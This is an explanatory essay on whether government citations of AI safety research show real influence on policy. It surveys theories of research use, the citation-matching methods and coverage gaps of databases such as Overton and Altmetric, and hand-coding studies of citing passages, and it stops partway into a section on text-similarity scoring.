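# Do government citations of AI safety research show real influence?

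## What does it mean for a government document to use research?

Some government strategies, reports and guidance on artificial intelligence cite research on making AI systems safe. Researchers and funders often count these citations as evidence that the research influenced policy. Since the 1970s, scholars have studied how governments use research, mostly in other fields such as health and immigration. Their work gives reasons to be careful with that inference and provides terms for describing what a particular citation shows.

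For example, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to advise organisations on deploying AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or making a payment. The framework describes agents as having "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" in pursuit of a goal the user sets. A footnote marks that sentence as "Adapted from the International AI Safety Report." That report is a survey of the evidence on advanced AI and its risks, written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

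The footnote is good evidence that someone at IMDA took the report's definition and reworked it, but it does little to show that the report changed anything Singapore decided. IMDA acknowledges in the same sentence that there is no consensus on what an agent is, so it could presumably have adapted a similar definition from somewhere else and given companies the same advice. A footnote three pages later is even weaker evidence of influence. It accompanies a list of four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to merely observing, and consists of the word "See" and the title of an essay on agent autonomy. The footnote alone doesn't show whether IMDA took the levels from the essay or an official added the essay as further reading.

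### What people count, and why

Citation databases use "policy document" broadly, to mean a text that a government, international body or think tank issues to set out, justify or inform policy. Overton, a company that runs one of these databases, defines the term in its post *Three things we've learned about policy citations* as "documents written by or primarily for policymakers". This includes white papers, draft bills and parliamentary transcripts, but also think-tank briefs, central-bank working papers and clinical guidelines. Overton concedes that some of these are arguably not policy at all. In *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy*, Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann (2025) found that think tanks use public policy and administration research more often than government organisations do. A paper could therefore collect a respectable number of citations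 in "policy documents" without any government having cited it.

A policy citation is a reference in a policy document to a piece of research, and the citing passage is the sentence or paragraph that contains it. AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and research on governing the most advanced models. The boundary is blurry. A study of bias in hiring software concerns a real harm from AI, but most people would not call it AI safety research, and a count of citations to "AI research" could consist largely of such studies.

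Counting citations is appealing mostly for practical reasons. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018), a study of childhood obesity policy in New South Wales, Australia, describes growing pressure on researchers and funding bodies to show value for money. Citation counts look objective, software can partly collect them, and they do not depend on researchers remembering and reporting their own successes. Interviews and surveys allow direct questions about influence, but the answers suffer from faulty recall. Even Overton, which sells citation data to universities, think tanks and publishers, calls policy citations "one narrow measure" of evidence use.

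### Weiss's seven meanings of use

Carol Weiss, who spent years working on research with the US government, argued in 1979 that people who complained about governments ignoring research were often thinking of only one kind of use. Her article, summarised on AcaWiki as *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguishes seven kinds of use.

In the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development and finally to application. Weiss thought this rare in the social sciences, where findings are seldom so compelling that people have to adopt them. In the problem-solving model, officials and researchers agree on a goal, and research helps to choose the means. Officials may use an existing study or commission a new one. Weiss called people's hopes for commissioned studies "wildly optimistic". For such a study to work, she said, there must be a well-defined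 decision, identifiable people must be responsible for it, and the issue must depend at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear and well supported, reach those people while they are still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. She allowed that single studies sometimes affected decisions directly, but said these were usually low-level, narrow decisions.

Research is also used in less orderly ways. In the interactive model, researchers, journalists, planners, politicians, interest groups and others pool what they know to make sense of a problem. In the political model, people have already taken sides, and each side uses whatever research supports its position. In the tactical model, the findings themselves matter little. An agency may use research to deflect criticism, or ally itself with well-known researchers for the prestige.

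Weiss believed that social research affects policy mostly through what she called enlightenment. Concepts and general ideas spread through informed circles until officials think in those terms, often without any particular study in mind. She did not think this was reliably good, because wrong ideas can spread the same way. Her seventh meaning treats research as one intellectual pursuit among others, which follows the fashions of its time just as policy does. That possibility makes citation counts harder to interpret. If public worry about a technology leads funders to pay for research on it and ministries to write strategies about it, the strategies may well cite the research even if the research changed nothing.

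### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Many later studies distinguish only three kinds of use. Instrumental use means applying research directly to a specific decision. Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand a problem without settling a particular decision. Symbolic use means invoking research to justify a position already taken; in a reference list, this is called ceremonial citation. Daviter (2015), in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*, traces the distinction between instrumental and conceptual use to early investigators who looked for direct effects of studies on decisions and found very few. By 1977, Weiss and others were arguing that these investigators had defined use too narrowly. Conaway, an education official who recommends Weiss's 1977 article to colleagues, concludes from it that officials turn to research more to understand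 a problem than to find the solution.

Officials' own reports modestly support this. Haunschild and colleagues cite a 2004 survey by Amara, Ouimet and Landry, in which government respondents rated how much university research mattered to them for each purpose. About 60% called it at least moderately important for conceptual purposes, 52% for symbolic ones and 40% for instrumental ones. These figures total well over 100%, so many respondents must have used research in more than one way. A label like "symbolic" therefore suits a particular use of research better than a paper or an official.

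Conceptual use is the hardest of these to see in a reference list. Weiss called the process "knowledge creep" and thought decision-makers might take five or ten years, or longer, to respond to accumulating evidence. By then an idea may be so familiar that nobody thinks to cite a source. In its 2021 *National AI Strategy*, the UK government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a broadly capable AI system whose aims diverge from those of people. The idea comes from AI safety research, but the sentence has no reference, so a citation count would miss it. It would also be hard to say which paper deserved credit. The strategy went on to commit officials to assessing long-term AI safety and risks.

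### Boswell on why governments want research

The idea of enlightenment broadened what counts as use, but it still assumed that governments want research in order to improve their policies. The political scientist Christina Boswell rejects that assumption in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009). She starts by observing that governments regularly disregard research, including research they commissioned. The usual explanations are that electoral pressure outweighs the findings, that officials lack the time or skill to absorb them, or that researchers produce work nobody can apply. Boswell grants each some truth, but none explains why governments that cannot or will not act on research keep paying for more of it.

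She answers that research has two symbolic functions besides the instrumental one. It can legitimise an organisation, because an agency that visibly draws on expertise looks competent and so has a stronger claim to resources or to control of a policy area. It can also substantiate a position, by lending authority to what an organisation or party already prefers and weakening its rivals' case. Boswell (2008) had earlier set out observable signs that distinguish these functions in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*.

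| Sign | Instrumental | Legitimising | Substantiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shapes the research | The organisation's performance targets | Outsiders' expectations of a proper research arrangement | The points in dispute |
| Decision-makers' interest in findings | Intensive | Weak | Some, chiefly in findings that support their preference |
| Publicity for the use of research | No obvious interest | Wide | Selective |

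The publicity row applies directly to citations, because a published reference is a form of publicity. On Boswell's account, an organisation that uses research for legitimacy has good reason to publicise it, while one that uses research only to do its job better has no particular reason to. If she is right, citations should over-represent symbolic use, except where a document's format demands sources regardless of motive, as clinical guidelines generally do. Her evidence is limited. She tested the scheme on the European Commission's immigration directorate, which she chose because conditions there favoured symbolic use, and called the exercise a "plausibility probe". But AI policy shares some of those conditions. She expects legitimising use where an organisation's position is insecure and its policy community acknowledges gaps in knowledge, and IMDA begins its guidance by acknowledging such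 a gap.

### Relevance, use and influence

These accounts do not agree on one definition of use. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reports that many researchers in the field complain of conceptual confusion and conclude that different purposes call for different definitions. For judging citations, the most useful distinction is between relevance, use and influence. A cited work is relevant if it is about the same subject as the citing text. The document uses the work if its text draws on the work's findings, concepts or arguments. The work has influence if the policy would have been different without it.

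Suppose a ministry decides that developers must test new AI models for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. After the rule is written, an official adds a reference to a paper about such tests. The paper is relevant, but the ministry has not yet used it. If the official then copies the paper's list of tests into an annex, the ministry has used the paper. But the paper has influenced the policy only if the decision or the content of the rule depended on it. It has had no influence if the ministry would otherwise have taken much the same list from another paper.

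These claims also require different evidence. Anyone can judge relevance by reading the paper and the citing passage. Showing use requires finding something in the passage that came from the paper. Influence is a claim about what would have happened without the research, and the finished document seldom settles it. Early drafts, dates and testimony from the people involved help more. Newson and colleagues concluded that citations in the obesity documents they studied did not always show influence on the policy process, only that the research was accessible and relevant. Haunschild and colleagues define the influence of experts as a shift in the content of policy and use citations as a proxy for it, but they concede that policy shifts usually have several causes and that isolating the role of research is not straightforward. For example, IMDA introduces the list of changes since the first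 version of the Singapore guidance by crediting feedback from more than 60 companies, so even a passage that plainly draws on research may have been included because of someone other than the researchers.

### Why symbolic use is not simply misuse

Some symbolic citations are dishonest, and Daviter quotes an early description of officials using analysis "selectively and often distortingly". But a document can represent research fairly even when the decision came first. If the ministry in the example cites its paper accurately, the paper supports the rule exactly as well as it would have if the minister had read it beforehand. Symbolic use also need not be cynical. Boswell notes that it can be a routine that officials follow because they take it for granted as the proper way to act. Policymakers themselves seem untroubled by it, and William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh insights on measuring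 research use* lists explaining and justifying a position among the things they say research helps them do.

A symbolic citation may also have effects that its author did not intend. Opponents can see which paper the government is relying on, read it, and object if it covers fewer cases than the policy does. Such objections work best where the parties accept that evidence should help to settle the dispute, which is also where Boswell expects organisations to use research to substantiate their positions. Weiss made the related point that, in political fights, a finding that attracts committed partisans has a better chance of affecting the outcome. She therefore wanted all sides to have access to the research, as a matter of fairness.

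Daviter goes further and objects to describing political use as a "fig leaf" over decisions made on other grounds. Organisations also use research to fight over what kind of problem something is, and the answer helps determine who handles it. The UK strategy committed central government to working with the national security apparatus to consider AI "as a top-level security issue". Research that presents AI as a security problem can support security officials' claim to a say in AI policy, while research that presents it as a consumer protection problem can support a different department's claim. An official may cite either purely to win the argument, but if the argument moves authority from one department to another, the research may have had more influence than a study that somebody carefully consulted on a point of detail.

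## How are citations in policy documents counted, and what do the counts miss?

Most counts of policy citations come from two commercial databases, Overton and Altmetric. Their software searches policy documents for references and matches them to records of research. A count therefore depends on which documents the database holds and which works the software can recognise. The software often fails to recognise AI safety research, because so much of it appears outside journals.

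### How Overton finds a citation

Overton starts from a list of sources, mostly the websites of governments, intergovernmental organisations and think tanks. According to Overton's *What are your criteria for adding new sources?*, staff look for organisations that regularly publish policy documents. They consider other groups case by case, partly by checking how often official documents cite them. Software then crawls each site and saves the documents with their titles, authors and dates. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, counted about 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources in June 2025.

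Overton's collection has some gaps that matter for AI policy. It generally doesn't include legislation, apart from the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. Overton also doesn't recheck a document's page unless the web address changes. If a ministry adds references to a report and uploads it to the same address, Overton doesn't count the new references.

Next the software has to find the references. In Crossref's *Drawing on the Research Nexus with Policy documents* (2024), Adie mentions seeing four or five referencing styles in a single document. Crossref is a registry where publishers record scholarly works, each with a permanent identifier called DOI. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* sets out the procedure:

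1. The software splits the text into chunks, typically paragraphs.
2. It scores each chunk for signs of a reference, such as italics, author names, journal names or "et al."
3. If the total score passes a threshold, it tries to pick out the title, source and year.
4. It uses these to search Crossref for scholarly works and Overton's own database for policy documents.
5. It compares each result with the original paragraph and accepts a match if the two are similar enough.

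Stricter matching thresholds produce fewer false matches but miss more real references, and Overton accepts more misses to avoid false matches. For scholarly works, it aims for at least 98% of its matches to be correct and to find at least 80% of references. It reports finding 95% or more when English-language sources cite journal articles, but those references are easier to match, so that figure is not a good guide to how well the software finds references to AI safety research.

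Finally, the software looks for the citing passage by linking a marker in the text, such as "[18]" or "(Smith 2020)", to an entry in the bibliography. It ignores the marker if it could match two entries. Overton tries this only when a document has a clear bibliography, and it does not support numbered footnotes. The Singapore guidance on AI agents puts its sources in footnotes, so a researcher would probably have to open the PDF to see which sentence cites the International AI Safety Report.

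### Altmetric, and why the databases disagree

An Altmetric developer writes a program to collect the policy documents from each source. The software first searches them for web links and identifiers such as DOIs, then tries to match written references against Crossref. Altmetric (2023) reported tracking 514 policy sources in 60 countries.

Overton and Altmetric give very different counts. Maleki and Holmberg, in *Policy Citations tracked by Overton.io versus Altmetric.com*, looked up 18,996 social science papers by researchers at Finnish institutions. Overton had at least one policy citation for 22% of them, and Altmetric for 5%. Fang and Zheng (2025), in *Database Selection for Measuring the Policy Impact of Scientific Papers*, compared the databases on about 17 million papers and also found that Overton had larger coverage. But only a small portion of the policy documents appeared in both,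 and each database included documents the other lacked.

Different tools can give very different policy citation counts for the same paper, even a famous one. In *Research Impact beyond the Academia 2*, Ng reports counts from March 2025 for an early study of a family infected with COVID-19. SciVal, a research evaluation tool that takes its policy data from Overton, showed 207 citations, Altmetric showed 64, and the Policy Citation Index showed none.

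Raw counts also need cleaning. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* (2025) searched for citations of 110 articles from a UK research unit on maternal and newborn health. Overton returned 188 documents, of which 115 remained after the researchers merged duplicates, translations and new editions, and removed irrelevant or unverifiable results. Fourteen of the discarded documents had cited an article only in a list of excluded evidence. Altmetric found 19 citations that Overton had missed.

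### How much research do policy documents cite?

One measure is the share of papers that policy documents cite. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019 against the policy documents Overton held in June 2020. Those documents had cited 3.9% of the papers at least once. The figure was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. It was about 0.4% for papers in conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work.

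Every paper in this sample had a DOI, so missing preprints (papers posted online before, or instead of, formal publication) don't fully explain the low figure for computer science. The policy documents in Overton cited little of the field. Still, 0.93% isn't a good forecast for AI safety research, most of which has appeared since 2019. Citations also take time to build up. Fang and colleagues found that policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) puts the average age of a cited work at around ten years, so a two-year-old safety paper will probably have few policy citations, even if officials eventually use it.

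Evaluators sometimes allow for such differences by comparing a paper with others from the same field and year. This works poorly for computer science because most of its comparison groups are too small. Szomszor and Adie treated 250 cited papers as the minimum for a reliable group. When papers were grouped by subfield and year, 83% of the groups in medicine reached that size, compared with 28% in computer science.

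The other percentage is the share of policy documents that cite research. Murat and colleagues found scholarly references in 7.7% of the documents in June 2025. Earlier, Fang and colleagues had found them in 14.5% of 2.73 million documents, using data to June 2020, and Szomszor and Adie in 11.8% of 4.85 million PDF files, in a paper that describes the database as of December 2021. The studies counted somewhat differently, and Overton has been adding government documents, which cite research least often, so the lower recent figure is not evidence that governments have been turning away from research.

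### What changes when only governments count

Overton includes think tanks and some NGOs to capture "the evidence and thinking that has influenced" policy as well as the policy itself. Its "think tank" category also includes charities and aid organisations. The first two columns of figures below come from Murat and colleagues, and the last is calculated from those two.

| Type of source | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research | Approximate share of all documents that cite research |
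|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 85.7% | 4.7% | 52% |
| Intergovernmental organisation | 8.0% | 20.9% | 22% |
| Think tank | 6.0% | 31.0% | 24% |
| Other | 0.3% | 68.3% | 3% |

Governments issue most policy documents but only about half of those that cite research. Think tanks issue one policy document in seventeen but about a quarter of those that cite research. The think tanks' large share is a particular problem for AI safety, where some of the organisations that do the research also write policy briefs. If a think tank cites its own technical paper in a brief, the citation shows only that it wants officials to read the paper.

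Counting only government sources makes the count easier to interpret, since a public body must at least have published the document. But the government category in Szomszor and Adie includes courts, banks and research centres, many of whose publications contain no decisions. Murat and colleagues also point out that a "source" is the place where Overton found a document, which may not be its author. Overton's documents include evidence that outside groups submit to parliamentary committees, so a research group that cites itself in a submission could appear to have been cited by a government. Counting only government sources also leaves out bodies such as the OECD, whose work on AI a government may follow more closely than another country's reports.

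Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, applied this restriction to 1.24 million documents from 2000 to 2024. They found that 52% cited only policy sources, such as reports by other governments, 24% cited only scholarly work, and 24% cited both. In total, 48% cited scholarly work, about ten times the 4.7% in the table, mainly because Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger left out documents with no references.

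Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger mainly studied whose knowledge governments cite, and they say explicitly that they do not aim to measure the direct impact of evidence on policy. Of the scholarly works, 43% had at least one author at a US institution. When governments cited policy sources, African governments cited documents from their own country 13% of the time, compared with 73% in a group made up mainly of Western European countries. The cited papers were also already well known, and the median one had 13 times as many academic citations as comparable publications. Governments may therefore cite a safety paper from a prominent American group partly because it is easy to find.

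The results also depend on which governments Overton covers well. The United States supplied 558,925 of the documents and China 1,726. Both countries matter a great deal for AI policy, but a "global" count from this database would show very little about how Chinese officials use safety research. Murat and colleagues report that the software has more trouble recognising references in Chinese and Japanese documents, so the Chinese documents Overton does hold probably cite more research than it detects.

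### What the counts miss in AI safety research

AI safety researchers publish some of their work in journals, but they also post preprints on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, and write think-tank papers and online forum posts. AI companies publish technical reports and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Overton can count a citation to any of these only if the work has a record in Crossref or Overton's own database.

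Overton states that it cannot currently match papers missing from Crossref, unless it has indexed them separately as policy documents. This is a serious obstacle for arXiv preprints. Leiden Madtrics' *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints* explains that arXiv registers its DOIs with a different agency, DataCite. This implies that Overton cannot match a paper that exists only on arXiv, although Overton's page does not mention arXiv. The page was last updated in February 2024, so Overton may have found a way to match such papers since then.

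Some arXiv papers avoid this problem because they later appear in a journal or conference proceedings. COMET (2025), a project to improve research records, linked 738,474 arXiv preprints to published versions in Crossref. If a ministry cites the preprint of such a paper, Overton's search may well find the published version, which usually has a similar title and authors. A match is less likely if the title has changed, and impossible before the published version exists. Overton also misses papers from conferences that don't register their proceedings with Crossref. Altmetric may do better where a document links directly to arXiv, because its *Required metadata for content tracking* lists arXiv numbers among the accepted identifiers.

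Overton can match citations of a think-tank paper if it tracks the think tank, but it records the paper as a policy document, so a search limited to citations of scholarly work will miss them. The same would probably happen to the International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote largely for governments. Citations of system cards and company reports are more likely to be missed altogether. AI companies are not governments, intergovernmental organisations or think tanks, so their reports will usually have no record in Overton's database, and few companies have reason to register them with Crossref. Much the same is true of forum posts.

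These gaps lower totals and also distort comparisons. Suppose ten ministries cite a law journal article on liability for AI accidents, and ten cite an arXiv paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Overton might show ten citations for the first and none for the second. A funder who ranked the two by policy citations would mostly be measuring where they were published, and would learn nothing about which one the ministries had relied on. National AI strategies are few enough that a researcher can avoid this problem by reading every footnote and link in them, instead of searching a database for citations to a list of papers.

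## What do coders find when they read the citing passages?

Researchers usually work out what each citation in a policy document does by hand coding, in which people read the citing passages and sort them into categories from a written scheme. Coders can usually determine where a citation appears and what statement it supports. They find it harder to agree on why the writer included it, and the text often doesn't show the reason.

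### Obesity policy in New South Wales

Newson and colleagues started from policy documents rather than from a list of papers. They collected 86 documents about childhood obesity that New South Wales agencies had produced between 2000 and 2015, including state plans, parliamentary reports, programme guides and requests for tender. They followed leads from one document to the next and asked current and former health officials what was missing. They had to request 24 of the documents (28%) from the state's health ministry because these were not publicly available. Documents about particular programmes, such as scoping papers and evaluations, were often the hardest to find, although one might expect research to shape the details in them.

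Of the 86 documents, 54 (63%) contained references, 40 (47%) cited research on obesity and 27 (31%) cited peer-reviewed research on obesity. Only 21 of those 27 were public, so a database covering only journal articles cited in public documents could have found relevant citations in at most a quarter of the collection.

One researcher did all the coding. For each of the 526 works that the documents cited on obesity, the coder recorded what kind of source it was, where it came from and how many documents cited it. Half of the works (263) were peer-reviewed publications, and for these the coder also noted whether they described the problem or evaluated an intervention. For each place where a document cited research, the team then noted whether the citation supported an argument, a decision or some other statement, whether it stood alone or beside other references, and whether the document explained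 why the work mattered.

Studies that described the problem usually supported the case for acting, for example by showing how common obesity was or what harm it did. Studies of interventions usually supported the choice of solution. Very few government plans and strategies cited an individual intervention study, and they usually relied on reviews instead. If national AI strategies follow the same pattern, they will cite a synthesis such as the International AI Safety Report more often than the experiments behind it.

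Sometimes the text clearly showed that officials had used the research. In a submission to a national inquiry into breastfeeding, the health department acknowledged that much of the information came from reports by a centre it funded, some of it word for word. Other citations were harder to interpret. The two most cited papers were each cited in eight documents, but none of the documents explained why officials had chosen those papers over similar ones. Newson and colleagues suggest that some writers may have reused references from earlier policy documents. In another submission, officials cited a paper on body-mass cut-offs that had little to do with the government's overall position.

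Newson and colleagues concluded from ambiguous citations like these that a citation shows access and relevance but not necessarily influence. Officials could have written the same sentence whether the research prompted the decision or they found it afterwards. The team found it very difficult to tell symbolic from instrumental use, and they thought this method could not establish conceptual use at all. They also found use that the reference lists missed. Some writers mentioned findings without a source, and others cited only a review, so nobody could tell which of its studies had mattered.

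The study covers one policy area in one Australian state. Only one person did the coding, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed.

### What the papers are cited for

In *How can policy document mentions to scholarly papers be interpreted?*, Yu, Murat and colleagues (2023) coded a much wider range of documents. They took up to five citations from each of the 187 policy sources in Altmetric's database in August 2020, for 885 records in total. A small institute could therefore contribute as many citations as a large ministry. The sample shows the variety of policy documents well, but its percentages may not hold for policy citations as a whole.

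The team discarded 256 records, or 29%. In 10.3% of the sample, the policy document was no longer online. Another 9.7% of the records came from texts that were not policy documents, such as theses and conference proceedings. In 7.0%, the coders could not find the paper in the document that supposedly cited it, and in 1.9% the "cited" paper was the policy document itself. The coders answered four questions about each of the remaining 629 records.

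| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Which part of the paper does the document mention? | A summary of the paper or its theme, 26.9%; a fragment, such as an opinion or a piece of data, 23.4%; a main part, usually a conclusion, 22.3%; unclear, 13.8%; none, 13.6% |
| What form does the citation take? | Reference list, 72.3%; footnote or endnote only, 18.8%; separate list in a chapter or appendix, 6.7% |
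| Where does it appear? | Explanation and argument, 47.4%; background and review, 22.6%; nowhere in the text, 12.2%; results, recommendations and measures, 3.8% |
| Why did the writer cite it? | To support an argument, 41.2%; to credit a source, 21.0%; to inform the reader, 18.3%; unclear, 11.6%; to build on the paper, 7.5% |

Crediting a source means saying where a concept, example or piece of data came from. Informing the reader covers background references and further reading, including notes that begin with "See". Building on a paper means making its content part of the policy document's own work, for example by developing a new proposal from its findings.

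Yu and colleagues conclude that most of these citations made real use of the papers, and that policy citations could therefore reflect the impact of research on policymaking. Their evidence for use is fairly good, but it shows little about influence. The coders could identify something from the paper in 72.6% of cases, or 57% if citations that mention only a title or a general theme are excluded.

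The small share of citations that appear in recommendations isn't strong evidence against influence either, because a recommendation on page 40 may depend on an argument, with its references, on page 12.

The 41.2% figure for "to support an argument" may include more than symbolic use, because Yu and colleagues counted any fact or conclusion in the policy document as an argument. If an official wrote that childhood obesity raises the risk of diabetes and cited a study, the citation would probably fall into this category, even if that study first persuaded the official to act.

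### How often coders agree

Three coders applied a first version of Yu and colleagues' scheme to 100 records. They discussed their disagreements with a fourth coder, revised the categories and tested them on another 100. After a last round of changes, one person coded the whole sample and a second checked 100 records.

| Coding question | Agreement at first | After revision | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
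| Part of the paper | 49% | 78% | 88% |
| Form | 92% | 98% | 84% |
| Location | 73% | 84% | 100% |
| Motive | 53% | 71% | 92% |

These percentages include agreement by chance. If two coders assigned the five broad motives at random, in the proportions in the earlier table, they would agree about 27% of the time, which is the sum of the squared shares (0.412² + 0.210² + 0.183² + 0.116² + 0.075²). On that basis, 71% agreement is about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For form, chance agreement is about 56% because nearly three-quarters of the citations are in reference lists, so the high figures for form are less impressive than they look.

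The rise from 53% to 71% shows that discussion and clearer definitions help, but not that the coders got better at identifying officials' reasons. For example, they separated citations that support an argument from citations that give the source of a topic partly by checking whether the policy document made its point in a complete sentence or just named a subject. This rule makes coding easier to repeat, but whether an official wrote a complete sentence is weak evidence of why they cited the paper.

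Disagreement between coders also limits what we can learn from automating the coding, because the usual way to test a program is to compare its answers with a person's. Suppose that every citation has one correct motive, and that two coders are equally accurate, make mistakes independently and rarely make the same one. If they agree 71% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.71. A perfect program would then match each coder only about 84% of the time, and a program that matched one coder 95% of the time would be reproducing some of that coder's mistakes.

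The final figure of 92% is more encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the scheme works, because the coders belonged to a small team that had discussed the categories at length. A new team, or a program, working only from the written definitions might do worse. Form and location are better suited to automation because anyone can check the answers against the document. Text-similarity scores avoid the problem of motive by measuring only whether the paper and the citing text are alike.

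Some researchers have directly coded how the cited research was used. In *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies*, a study of Makerere University in Uganda, a doctoral student developed codes for instrumental and symbolic citation, and a research associate corroborated them. They settled differences by discussion, which gives each citation a single code but hides how hard it was to agree on. They also coded a citation as instrumental when the research framed a health problem, which others would call conceptual use. Two studies can therefore report different shares of "instrumental" citations even if officials used the research in the same way.

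A more cautious option is to code only what a document states outright. *Measuring use of research evidence in public health policy* did this for 128 policies, recording the type of information each policy referred to and the purpose of the reference. This reduces guesswork but misses research that officials used without mentioning it.

### Asking the person who wrote the document

Makkar, Brennan and colleagues (2016), in *The development of SAGE*, tried to fill these gaps by adding an interview. In SAGE (Staff Assessment of enGagement with Evidence), a rater uses a policy document and an interview of about 40 minutes with the official most involved in producing it to score four kinds of research use: instrumental, conceptual, tactical and imposed. Tactical use is SAGE's name for symbolic use, and imposed use means using research because the organisation requires it. Under the Sax Institute's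 *Instructions on using the SAGE scoring tool*, raters credit research that officials used in developing a document even if the document never mentions it.

Each kind of use has a maximum score of nine. *Using conjoint analysis to develop a system of scoring policymakers' use* (Makkar, Williamson and colleagues, 2015) bases the points on surveys in which experts in health policy and research rated invented combinations of actions. Of the 361 experts invited, 54 completed the surveys. On the resulting scale, research that informed the core of a decision gets 6.90 points for instrumental use, and research that only supplied extra details gets 2.15.

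In *How was research engaged with and used*, Williamson, Makkar and Redman scored 131 documents from six health agencies in Sydney. The averages were 6.91 for tactical use, 5.83 for instrumental use, 5.60 for conceptual use and 3.97 for imposed use. Officials evidently often used research in several ways while working on the same document. One explained that without up-to-date research to build a consensus, the steering committee would still have been debating the same points. This use of research was tactical, but it also helped to get the policy finished.

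The scores are probably higher than they would be for a typical document, since the Sax Institute notes that agencies chose documents that best showed their use of research. Raters also gave tactical points when an official used research to inform stakeholders about a health issue, which can happen well before a decision. The high tactical score therefore doesn't show that officials mostly decided first and looked for support later.

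Interviews and reference lists can also differ on which sources officials use. In earlier interviews and surveys, policymakers said they were most likely to ask colleagues for information and much less likely to look for academic research. But in 80 Australian government publications from 2010 to 2017, peer-reviewed journal articles were the most common type of source, with 1,836 of the 4,649 references. Both findings can be true because people rarely cite conversations with colleagues. A study that used only reference lists would overstate how much officials depend on journals, while one that used only interviews could miss papers that officials had cited and forgotten.

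Raters still disagree when an interview is added. Makkar (2017) reports a test with 60 interviews, in which nine experts scored 20 each and two non-expert coders scored all 60. The reliability measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when scores depend more on the document and less on the rater. Reliability for a single expert was only 0.25 for instrumental use, 0.35 for conceptual use and 0.47 for tactical use, compared with 0.62, 0.62 and 0.74 for a single non-expert.

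Each expert saw only some of the interviews, which may explain part of the gap. Makkar also suggests that the experts applied their own rules, based on their knowledge of particular areas of health policy, whereas the other coders kept to the instructions. He regards the experts' rules as meaningful rather than as noise. If he is right, the more consistent raters were not necessarily more accurate, and a program that follows a coding scheme perfectly might not be either.

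### One passage, coded

Newson and colleagues quote a passage that shows how much a reader can learn without an interview. It comes from a 2012 New South Wales plan and concerns Go4Fun, a programme for overweight and obese children aged 7 to 13 and their parents. The plan says that commercial services mainly cater for adults. Citing a 1988 study, it then says research suggests that younger children need their parents' involvement to adopt and keep up healthier habits.

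The table uses some of the questions from the two coding studies and the Sax Institute's *SAGE scoring tool*. SAGE normally covers all the research behind a document, so using it for one citation is a simplification.

| Scheme | Question | Answer | Who can decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newson and colleagues | What does the citation support? | The case for involving parents | Reader |
| Newson and colleagues | Does the passage explain why this study matters? | No | Reader |
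| Yu and colleagues | Which part of the study does it mention? | Apparently a conclusion | Reader with a copy of the study |
| Yu and colleagues | Where does it appear? | In the explanation of the programme | Reader |
| Yu and colleagues | Why did the writer cite it? | To support an argument, under the scheme's rules | Reader for the category, drafter for the real reason |
| SAGE | Does the plan identify specific research? | Yes | Reader |
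| SAGE, instrumental | Did the study inform the core of the decision? | Unknown | Drafter |
| SAGE, conceptual | Did it improve officials' understanding of the problem? | Unknown | Drafter |
| SAGE, tactical | Did officials use it to justify a decision they had already made? | Unknown | Drafter |

The same sentence in the plan could earn different scores depending on how the team used the 1988 study. If the drafter says that the team read the study and decided to involve parents because of it, the citation would earn at least 6.90 points for instrumental use. If the team had already decided to involve parents and then asked someone to find a supporting study, the citation would earn zero points for instrumental use and at least 2.21 for tactical use.

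In this case, even the official who drafted the plan might not know the answer. According to the plan, Go4Fun was adapted from an existing evidence-based programme. If that programme already involved parents, its designers may have decided to involve them years earlier, perhaps after reading different research. The drafter could then explain why the plan cited the 1988 study, but a researcher would have to ask the designers why the programme involved parents.

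## Can a text-similarity score show that a cited paper is relevant?

Hand coding is slow, and coders often disagree about motives. A computer can instead score each citation by comparing the text of the cited paper with that of the policy document. Mokarrama and Alhoori (2025) did this for research on children and young people in *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents*, and concluded that the cited papers are "mostly relevant" to the documents. This may well be true, but their scores don't show it, mainly because they didn't score any papers that the documents did not cite.

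### Which papers they scored

Mokarrama and Alhoori searched Overton for papers that US policy documents had cited between 2000 and 2022, using thirty keywords such as "child", "teenage" and "school". A few keywords, such as "foster" and "college", could also match papers that have little to do with young people. The researchers removed duplicates and incomplete records, then excluded every paper with more than ten US policy citations, after which the sample was much smaller.

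| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Papers with one to ten US policy citations | 52,279 |
| Papers with a PDF they could download | 5,884 |
| Papers with usable files for both the paper and a citing document | 2,301 |
| Papers with a score (titles / abstracts / full texts) | 1,890 / 2,008 / 2,280 |
| Papers left after removing outliers | 1,607 / 1,638 / 1,997 |

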